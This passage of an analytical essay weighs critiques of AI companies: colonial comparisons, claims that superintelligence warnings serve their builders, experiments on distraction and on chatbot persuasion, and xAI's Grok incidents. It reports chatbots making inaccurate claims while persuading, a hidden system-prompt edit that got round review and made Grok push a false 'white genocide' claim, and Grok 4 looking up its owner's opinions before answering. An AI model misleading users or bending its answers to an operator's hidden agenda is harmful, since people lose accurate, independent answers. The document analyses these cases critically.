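Karen Hao, a journalist whose book *Empire of AI* (2025) is about OpenAI, applies the colonial comparison to the whole industry. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, she says the way Silicon Valley develops AI is "pretty much how empires of old operated". In her account, the companies dispossess most of the world of land, labour, minerals and data, and control knowledge by influencing which research gets done on what AI can and cannot do. She says they also claim a civilising mission, presenting themselves as the good empire that must control the technology because a bad actor or a rogue AI could destroy humanity.

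The civilising mission is the most distinctive part of her case. Mill could not explain what would keep a colonial government good, and the same question applies to an AI company that promises progress for everyone while answering to almost nobody. But a doctrine of progress is common among people who want power, and it makes them colonisers only if they also rule others or take something from them.

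In 2022, Hao was more careful about violence. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order*, her introduction to a series in MIT Technology Review, she wrote that saying the industry was repeating the violence of European colonialism would diminish past traumas. Slavery and massacre are a large part of what people remember about empires, so a comparison that leaves them out may mislead even when its author acknowledges the omission.

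She concludes from the comparison that poorer countries should stop offering themselves as "data rich" suppliers to Silicon Valley and build small, specialised systems of their own. Her model for this is Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand that wanted to transcribe its archive of recordings in te reo Māori, a language that colonial policy had nearly wiped out. The station built a speech recognition tool in constant consultation with its community and refused to give the data to large technology companies. The project shows that a community can get a useful tool without giving up its data. But it would not give that community any say over the large systems that others build, which are the ones that most worry people who fear AI takeover or power concentration.

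### A historian's objections

The fullest criticism of this language comes from the Boston University historian Quinn Slobodian in *Digital Bandung* (The Ideas Letter, 2026). He does not defend the companies, and he thinks talk of empire is better than the earlier talk of brainwashing because it draws attention to power, land and energy. But he objects that the critics' picture of empire is too simple to explain much.

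Most people do not notice when a company collects their data and usually learn of it from somebody else, whereas people under direct colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it. Slobodian concedes that other harms are easy to notice, such as living next to a polluting data centre or losing work because of an algorithm.

Critics also tend to imagine an empire as a single centre crushing everyone else. Slobodian replies that empires preferred to spend as little as possible and so ruled through local authorities and merchants. He proposes the term "comprador", a word for the local middlemen European traders relied on. Empires traded as well as plundered, often in goods that local people wanted. Phones and apps likewise give their users real pleasure, and he asks the critics what follows if people don't want to be liberated.

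Many users also profit from the companies. More than half of Americans own shares in the large technology firms, directly or through pensions and funds, and Slobodian finds almost no parallel for this in the history of empires. He therefore suggests that users in rich countries are "digital creoles", who are exploited but also benefit, rather than "digital natives". He uses "creole" for settlers who intermarried with indigenous people. Benedict Anderson's history of nationalism, which he also draws on, uses it for people of European descent born in the Americas, who resented Spain's control but benefited from the order it had created. Anderson's sense may be an even better fit for Americans who use the companies' services and own their shares through a pension fund.

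Slobodian accepts that "empire" can mobilise people, and he sees no reason for them to avoid the word if it directs outrage at real injustices. But he thinks it also misleads them about what to do. Hao likes to end speeches with the line "when people rise, empires fall", but historically empires fell for many reasons, and nation-states usually replaced them. Slobodian calls today's equivalent "counter-colonisation", in which governments acquire the practical ability to control technology in their own territory. The title of his essay refers to Bandung, the Indonesian city where Asian and African governments met in 1955 to seek independence from both Cold War blocs. His main present-day examples are Brazil's legal action against Elon Musk's platform X and its efforts to keep data in the country.

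He gives two reasons why critics of data colonialism seldom call for this. China, which has done the most to keep foreign platforms out, also censors its citizens. And anyone who follows Quijano will expect national control to pass the data to a new elite while leaving the old hierarchies in place. Slobodian sees an alternative in class politics, through strikes by technology workers and user-owned platforms.

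### How far the reply succeeds

Couldry and Mejias answered Slobodian on 1 December 2026. They take him to be saying that colonialism is at most a loose metaphor for ordinary capitalism. They reply that data colonialism is more than a metaphor and most accurately describes how AI corporations relate to human life. They agree that capitalism still orders the world, and say they aim to trace the colonial continuities that led to its present stage. They also insist on distinguishing colonialism from empire.

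A company can be both capitalist and colonial, as Rhodes's was, which is a good answer to the charge that proponents of the term "data colonialism" have mistaken capitalism for something else. The remaining question is how much the colonial label adds. It may help explain why cheap labour is available in Nairobi, but it is much less help in explaining why a company in California tracks shoppers in Ohio, since the search for profit seems enough to explain that.

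The objection about local intermediaries barely weakens the two principles. Neither specifies how colonisers rule, so a seizure through local partners still counts, and Slobodian's evidence shows that real colonisers usually had such partners. His objection does count against telling the story with only two sides. In a separate case, Ethiopian petitioners are suing Meta in Kenya's High Court, alleging that its algorithms amplified hateful posts during the Tigray war. Gunmen killed one petitioner's father, a chemistry professor, in 2021 after such posts named him. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs and has in effect taken Meta's side. "Comprador" describes the government's position better than "coloniser" or "colonised" does, and it suggests that pressure on Meta alone will not be enough.

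If colonial trade also brought people things they wanted, then the comparison with colonialism can hold even though people enjoy their phones. Their enjoyment does make it harder to persuade them that they need liberating.

A more serious difference, though perhaps not a decisive one, is that people may not notice their data being taken. Pettit holds that people can be dominated without knowing it, and they can likewise have something seized without noticing. Still, much of the force of the word "colonialism" comes from the memory of people who knew very well what was happening to them, as data workers do and the average user does not.

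Share ownership is the hardest objection to answer, because the first principle requires that the seizure benefit an elite. Couldry and Mejias could reply that, by the Federal Reserve's figures, the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of household-held shares. That would defend the claim about an elite, but many people whose data the companies take would still gain, if only a little. The objection does not apply to a labeller in Nairobi on $2 an hour. Couldry and Mejias had already said in 2021 that data colonialism could occur anywhere but was especially harmful where it overlapped with the legacy of historical colonialism. Slobodian's evidence favours reserving the word for those places.

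Whether the description is literally accurate depends on the definition. Colonialism in the usual sense includes rule by one people over another, which the two principles leave out. By that standard, an oil company that took resources all over the world and talked of progress would be a colonial power even if it governed nobody. *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"* makes the related complaint that Couldry and Mejias treat colonialism as a fixed essence and neglect its historical roots. Couldry and Mejias can define the term as they like, and they say openly that the new colonialism differs from the old. But readers who hear "colonialism" will think of governors and armies, and the word gets its authority from that narrower meaning.

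Couldry and Mejias (2024) also say, in *Today's colonial data grab is deepening global inequalities*, that the first step towards resisting this order is to name it for what it is. The name may well help people in different countries see that they have a common opponent, but they may not need it to win a particular dispute. The thirty moderators are seeking compensation for trauma and exploitation, and a Kenyan court can decide that claim without ruling on whether Meta is a colonial power.

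## The argument that warnings of superintelligence serve those who build it

Some critics go further than Karen Hao's complaint about the AI companies' civilising mission and argue that fear of superintelligence mainly benefits the people building it. O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for the magazine Noema. He too uses the language of conquest, writing that the coming machine "has colonized our collective imagination". In his account, technology executives are the ones who dominate, and the story about the machine is one of the ways they do it.

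The essay claims that the idea of superintelligence comes from a narrow and well-funded circle, that companies profit from it, that it draws attention away from the harm AI already does, and that it is speculation. Each of these claims could be true without the others. For instance, a company can profit from a true warning, and an imaginary danger can distract people even if nobody profits from it.

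### Where the idea came from

O'Sullivan starts with the RAND Corporation, the American think tank where Cold War strategists planned for nuclear war and, he says, came to treat intelligence as pure calculation. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would be the last invention humanity would ever need to make. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed a detailed theory of such machines, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wide audience. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, supplied money and people. O'Sullivan concludes that the idea has spread because of this backing, not because experts broadly agree that it is urgent.

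This may well explain why so many people now talk about superintelligence, but it does not show whether they are right. Armies, for example, paid for much of the early computer research, which still produced working machines. O'Sullivan partly accepts the point. He compares the theory to medieval theology, "brilliant and intricate" but cut off from real AI systems, yet he also credits its inventors with clarifying questions of control that later informed more practical policy work.

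An idea's origin matters more when it has shaped the idea's content. Grba (2025) notes in *Insidious Imaginaries*, for example, that Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk included a failure to reach technological maturity or to spread beyond Earth. By that definition, a fair and sustainable society without major technological progress would count as a catastrophe alongside nuclear war. Many people outside the technology industry would reject the definition but could still fear that AI will kill or permanently subjugate them. Grba is less convincing in arguing that software has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose, because in the usual argument that AI would seek power, control is only a means to other goals.

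*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that studies automated decision-making, takes long-term risks seriously but rejects superintelligence as the sole focus of policy. It mainly criticises longtermism, which it defines as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate decisions. A longtermist can multiply even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people, and the result will outweigh anything that affects only the present. Loi and colleagues object that the 1 per cent is a personal judgement, unlike the measured frequency of heads in a series of coin tosses, and that the multiplication gives a false impression of precision.

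Loi and colleagues are right about the probability, but the argument doesn't depend on counting future people. About eight billion people are alive today, and a 1 per cent chance of killing them all is an expected loss of 80 million lives. The dispute is therefore about how likely the catastrophe is. They also suspect that longtermists favour dangers with short, simple causal chains because these are easier to model. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, which could leave governments unable to cooperate against an existential threat. Loi and colleagues consider this route to disaster about as plausible as misaligned AI. If so, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to care about the harm AI does now.

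### Who gains from the warnings

A firm that may be building humanity's last invention can ask investors to overlook its losses, and O'Sullivan thinks this explains why Microsoft would put $13 billion into OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, can warn of the danger and still press on by arguing that someone less responsible might otherwise build superintelligence first. A company's safety team can make ordinary regulation look trivial by publishing papers on human extinction. Loi and colleagues add that a distant catastrophe costs a company nothing today, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if AI kills everyone.

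The point about costs holds only while nobody acts on the warning. MIRI wants governments to halt or strictly limit the development of superintelligence, which would ruin the plans of OpenAI and its main rivals. Smaller measures cost money too. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk partly out of concern that it could burden the state's AI companies. They add that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have typically played down their products' risks.

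Some people with a stake in AI also doubt these warnings. Nick Clegg, when he ran global affairs at Meta, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and expressed doubt about speculative predictions. His position is close to the critics' argument, and it suited Meta, which was building large models.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is a clearer case. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* with MIRI's statement of the problem and with the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms. It calls the three outlooks "imaginaries", shared visions of the future that shape what governments fund and regulate.

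| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected future** | Superintelligence disempowers or kills humanity | Growth and abundance | AI deepens existing inequality |
| **What could change it** | An internationally agreed halt or strict limits | Regulation and pessimism | Research led by marginalised communities; refusal to build harmful systems |
| **Who should decide** | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs and markets | The communities that AI affects |

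Andreessen has the most obvious financial interest of the three, and he regards warnings of catastrophe as an obstacle to progress. His view counts against any simple link between investing in AI and predicting doom, although his manifesto cannot represent everyone who shares his outlook. Critics sometimes fail to distinguish his position from that of the people who give the warnings. In a review of academic work on existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) say that Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped to move the existential-risk agenda into the centre of American policymaking, but Andreessen attacks that agenda in his manifesto.

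Oldenburg and Papyshev criticise all three texts as deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. This seems unfair, since a prediction that something will happen unless people act assumes that they can act. O'Sullivan makes a similar complaint about executives who say that nobody can stop AI. That complaint is fairer, because the executives' companies benefit if people believe them.

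Company interest is least able to explain warnings from people who gave something up to speak. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 mainly to criticise the company freely. The signatories of that year's statement on extinction included many academics and others without the executives' potential self-interest. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. If they were right, the company tried to keep its staff from giving specific warnings while its chief executive gave general ones. This fits a narrower version of O'Sullivan's argument, in which companies welcome talk about the power of AI but resist evidence about their own products.

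Academics have interests too. O'Sullivan says that young researchers turn to superintelligence because they see money and prestige in it. But researchers who study bias also depend on funders, and one of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. An interest is a good reason to check someone's claims, and checking them requires looking at the evidence about AI itself.

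### Whether superintelligence is still speculative

O'Sullivan says that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since at least the mid-twentieth century, and that the date keeps slipping. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi says there had been "exactly zero instances" of the runaway self-improvement that Good described. He adds that experiments designed to produce it had brought modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off, and that no leading model had proposed a new kind of AI design that its makers had not supplied.

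El Louadi also argues that research spending was yielding less progress. Spending rose every year, but the annual gain on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the test has a maximum score and yearly gains were bound to shrink as models approached it.

A year later, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, so this is not the process Good had in mind, but AI's contribution to its own improvement is no longer "zero".

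AI also produces some of the new ideas. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse* that the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. A computer can check such a proof line by line, so nobody has to rely on a company's claims about what its product can do.

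The complaint about slipping dates is also weaker now. El Louadi's paper attacks *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In November 2026 the group behind it, the AI Futures Project, brought its forecasts forward in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The update's contributors may be wrong, but they all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down.

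O'Sullivan is right to call superintelligence hypothetical, but what follows for policy is less clear. El Louadi wants governments to prioritise risks that people can already observe, such as job losses and the concentration of computing power, over those that nobody has observed. In 2025 he put self-improving AI and misaligned superintelligence in the second group. Within a year, AI was leading a measurable share of AI research, and AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests. Governments that rank dangers by what has already happened will rank any new danger low until it is late to prevent it.

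### Power through accepted ideas

Bahrami (2025), a design researcher at Lancaster University, also thinks that speculation about human extinction draws attention away from the people who control AI, but he wants a better account of the power they have. He starts from hegemony, which is rule that rests largely on the consent of the ruled and the ideas they accept. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci described it as the intellectual and moral leadership of a ruling class. Michel Foucault thought of power as spread throughout society, with nobody in charge of the whole. Bahrami thinks AI combines both kinds of power and calls the result "AIgemony".

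Bahrami defines AIgemony as influence that humans and AI exercise by acting on each other, and that lets certain people shape "dominant narratives", the stories that others come to accept as common sense. His example is the American Dream, which promises success to anyone who works hard and so can make people who start with few advantages blame themselves when they fail. Such stories used to be the same for everyone. AI can fit a story to each person and adjust it to their response, which makes the influence harder to notice. But Bahrami argues that AIgemony is also unstable because people can use the same tools to check facts and spread their own stories, so it does not automatically benefit the elite.

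Bahrami says that AI is "not an agent in itself" but has an "agential quality", which comes partly from how people use it and partly from its algorithms' relative autonomy. He can therefore warn that powerful people may blame AI for their own decisions. His view does little to refute the fear of AI takeover, though, because by "AI" he generally means narrow systems built for specific tasks. He also describes a ladder on which AI rises from tool to assistant, peer and then superior, gaining autonomy at each step. If AI can reach the top, his denial of agency applies to the systems he had in mind in 2025 but not to every system people might build.

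Pettit would probably not call all of this domination, because he requires an agent that is aware of its power, and Bahrami says AI can produce hegemonic outcomes that no individual or group intended. But Bahrami names dominant groups as the main force behind AIgemony, so in many cases there would still be somebody to hold to account.

The concept of hegemony makes O'Sullivan's claim about the collective imagination testable with survey experiments. If the story of superintelligence had become hegemonic, most people would accept it as common sense and worry less about the harms it hides.

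### What the experiments on distraction found

Critics claim that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this argument and told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". O'Sullivan's examples of present harms include the handheld devices that plan Amazon warehouse workers' routes and monitor their toilet breaks. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow urgent problems.

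Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

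One group of participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

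The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly raised it. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read.

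Only one result suggests that existential warnings distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so some would appear to succeed by chance. After a correction for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and found no such drop, so the earlier result was probably due to chance.

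The experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightening people about the future makes them forget the present. They also suggest that superintelligence had not become common sense, at least among the American and British participants in 2024. However, they measured reactions to a few headlines, not the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm as serious, whereas a foundation has a limited budget and a parliament has limited time. Hoes is fairly cautious herself. She told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

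### Headlines, money and hearings

News coverage gives the distraction claim little support. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examines 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported harms or risks from AI. An article could cover several kinds of harm or risk.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| **Societal, such as job losses and political deception** | 50.6% |
| **Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination** | 32.9% |
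| **Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI** | 14.2% |
| **Content safety, such as abusive material** | 8.3% |
| **Existential** | 7.2% |
| **Environmental** | 1.9% |

Existential risk received far less coverage than jobs, deception, privacy or discrimination. But the environmental damage that O'Sullivan complains about received only a quarter as much coverage as existential risk, which gives critics some support. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort the articles, and it sorted some categories too poorly for them to use the results. These included risks to do with structure and power, so the study cannot show whether journalists neglect the power of AI companies, which is the critics' main concern.

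The evidence on money is thinner. Loi and colleagues say that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research, a figure from a 2023 overview. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's current harms and its use in the public interest. The two sums are hard to compare because the first counts grants already made and the second is a pledge. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its 2021 grant was $0.57 million over five years. At least one important funder of work on current harms therefore kept funding it after the statement, though nobody knows what it would have given without the statement.

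All these sums are small beside what investors spend on building AI. Swoboda and colleagues cite $25.2 billion of investment in generative AI in 2023, nearly eight times the previous year's total. They doubt that talk of extinction caused the increase, and think it more likely that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the concern about extinction. People who study bias and people who study AI takeover may compete for the same grants, but both groups have far less money than the companies they study.

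Money can also buy access to policymakers. Loi and colleagues report that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. This is a real channel of influence, but Loi and colleagues do not show what the adviser changed, and Oldenburg and Papyshev also say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers.

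As evidence of distraction, O'Sullivan cites recent American, British and European rules that make some of their strongest demands on large future systems, although the American order also covers bias, fraud and job losses. Records of what politicians discuss suggest a different distraction, the promised benefits of AI. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), ten of the sixteen participants in the US Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024 came from industry. They spoke of AI's vast potential benefits, senators largely accepted what they said, and current harms received less attention as a result.

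*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in the reports of 18 state committees on AI. The committees gave more weight to benefits than to risks, and their discussions of risk tended to be brief and vague. Few mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. In these reports, at least, the hope of benefits seems to have drawn more attention away from present harms than fear of AI did.

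Critics have a better case against academic research. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Many defined AI by comparing it with humans, and some assumed that it would become conscious. The review left out reports and online essays, where much of the serious argument about AI takeover has appeared. Carlsmith's six-step argument, for example, does not assume that AI will be conscious. But researchers who study how humanity might lose control of AI should pay more attention to who controls it now.

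Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but they accept that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias might spend money on removing prejudiced text from a model's training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this useless. Whether either concern distracts from the other depends on how probable and how bad each harm is. Calling one a distraction assumes that it matters less, which is usually the point in dispute.

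The warnings may also have less effect on the public than either side supposes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and do not see themselves in the story. When the researchers tested messages on 1,063 people, they found more concern when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. That makes warnings of extinction less useful to campaigners who want a halt, and it also makes it less likely that companies can use them to distract the public.

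### Who should act on a true warning

The strongest part of O'Sullivan's argument holds even if superintelligence could kill or subjugate everyone. An executive who concludes from this danger that his own company should build it must also assume that somebody will build it anyway, that his company will be more careful than its rivals, and that the public cannot make the decision in time. The danger does not establish any of these assumptions. If anything, the greater the danger, the more evidence people should demand before they trust one company with superintelligence.

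O'Sullivan worries instead that the threat of extinction will make public deliberation seem a luxury, and that people will lose their say because of a story about hypothetical machines. He doubts that the companies would restrain themselves, citing the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. That leaves the question of what would keep the rulers good, which Mill left unanswered in the case of colonial rule.

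The same question applies to people with no stake in the companies. The worldwide halt MIRI wants would need a body with the power to inspect data centres and shut them down. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that MIRI's approach favours experts and central coordination. Such a body might prevent a takeover and still dominate people in Pettit's sense if nobody could contest its decisions.

O'Sullivan's proposals include giving citizens' assemblies real authority over contentious uses of AI, such as facial recognition, and putting key computing resources under public or cooperative ownership. He would also consider requiring developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it, and limiting the most dangerous research through international agreements. People who fear AI takeover also have reason to support these last two measures, because neither leaves the decision to the companies.

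## Persuasion experiments and the changes to Grok: who does the manipulating

Researchers have measured how much chatbots can change people's political opinions, but it is harder to say who is doing the manipulating. It could be the software, which chooses the words, or the company or customer that decides what the software should argue for. O'Sullivan's complaint that talk of powerful machines hides their owners is strongest if the owners make that decision. Pettit's requirement that a dominating party be aware of its power also supports treating the owners, rather than the software, as the dominating party.

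### How far a conversation moves opinion

In 2025, the journal Science published the largest set of experiments, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Across the experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with 19 AI models about 707 political positions. In each conversation, the researchers told the model which position to defend. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

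On average, the conversations moved people by 9.4 points. If a control group that had no persuasive conversation ended at 50 on the scale, the people who had talked with the AI would end at about 59, roughly the distance from undecided to mild agreement. The average does not show whether most people moved a little or a few moved a lot. A month after participants talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift remained.

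Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a model persuasive. Companies first train a model on a huge amount of text, then adjust its behaviour in a stage called post-training.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| **Ten times as much computing power in the initial training** | 1.6 |
| **The March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version, thought to be the same size** | 3.5 |
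| **A second model that picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models)** | 2.3 |
| **An instruction to use facts and evidence, in place of "Be as persuasive as you can"** | 2.3 |
| **Information about the person** | 0.4 |

Post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructions to the model increased it by up to 27 per cent. Personalisation, the technique that made Cambridge Analytica notorious, never added more than one percentage point.

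These results have mixed implications for the concentration of power. A company with better post-training methods could gain a real advantage over everyone else. But the reply-picking method made a small open model, which anyone can download, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so model size alone does not keep persuasive AI in the hands of a few large firms.

Models persuaded best when they made many checkable claims, but the more claims they made, the less accurate they tended to be. In fact-checking, 81 per cent of all claims were rated accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 78 per cent under other instructions and 62 per cent when researchers told it to rely on facts and evidence. The researchers estimate that a model with every persuasive feature would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.1 points among those who disagreed at the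 start, and that 30 per cent of its claims would be wrong.

False claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of generating so many claims so quickly.

### Against expert persuaders

A 9-point shift would mean less if a good human speaker could do the same. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments in which AI and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. AI still beat the debaters by 4.6 points, the canvassers by 5.9 and the ordinary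 people by 8.2.

The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but they improved only slightly. They matched the AI when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The AI's advantage in these experiments therefore seems to come from the volume of its claims rather than from insight into the listener. Among the people it talked to, the sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims.

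The effect also extended to donations. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked with AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked with canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

Most of these effects had worn off when the researchers questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision to donate. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

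Elections take place on a fixed day, so a campaign could time its conversations for the last week, but votes are harder to shift than opinions on policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a 2025 experiment in Nature with more than 2,000 participants. A chatbot set up to favour Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes. Outside a study, the campaign would also have to get voters to start such a conversation and stay in it. In the 2026 experiments, the typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers paid people to take part.

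In all these experiments, people decided what the AI should argue for, and the AI decided how to argue for it, including which false claims to make. "Manipulator" would therefore fit whoever gave the instructions better than it fits the software. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if every campaign had equal access to the best models, the suppliers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. That would give power to the companies that build persuasive AI, whoever their customers are.

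### The instruction of May 2025

Operators can change what a chatbot tells people without a new model. Before a user's question reaches the model, the operator adds instructions called the system prompt, which users do not normally see. Anyone who can edit those instructions can change the answers everyone gets.

Someone edited the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. For a few hours that day, Grok kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about the killing of white people there, in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had earlier accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people".

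SpaceDaily reports that when a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with "white genocide", it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject. This reply is poor evidence by itself, because chatbots can invent explanations for their own behaviour. But xAI confirmed that a change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that nobody had authorised the change and that it broke company policies. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI also said that the change had circumvented its process for reviewing edits to the prompt.

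xAI promised to make Grok's system prompts public, tighten the review of changes and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It then posted the prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The Decoder (2025) notes that the company had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

The evidence does not show that Musk ordered the May edit. If xAI's account is right, someone who got around the review briefly had more say over Grok's answers than all its users together. If the account is wrong, the company made the edit deliberately. In either case, a person wrote the instruction and used Grok to pursue a human aim, which fits the critics' description.

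The edit was a poor attempt at persuasion, because the answers had nothing to do with the questions and people noticed within hours. A more careful instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer, especially since participants in the 2026 experiments could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The incident is good evidence that operators can secretly steer a chatbot, but little evidence of how often they do, because outsiders mostly learn of the clumsy attempts.

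### Looking up the owner's opinion

Responsibility for Grok's behaviour in July 2025 is harder to assign. Early that month it began calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok's prompt had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that xAI removed that line on 8 July. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models do not precisely understand their system prompts and that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content. xAI presumably wanted only a blunter chatbot, which suggests that operators can influence a model's behaviour without always getting the result they intended.

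Days later, users of the new Grok 4 found that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking the model to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The summary of its reasoning showed that it searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, on the grounds that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". It answered "Israel". Another user saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked which side "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides' arguments.

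Willison did not find another hidden instruction that would explain this. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which told it to look for sources representing all parties to a controversy and did not tell it to consult Musk. Willison guessed that Grok used Musk's opinions as a guide to its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

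On 15 July xAI gave nearly the same explanation. It said that when Grok was asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI published two changes to the prompt, which Willison reproduced. One requires Grok to answer from its own analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The other tells it not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

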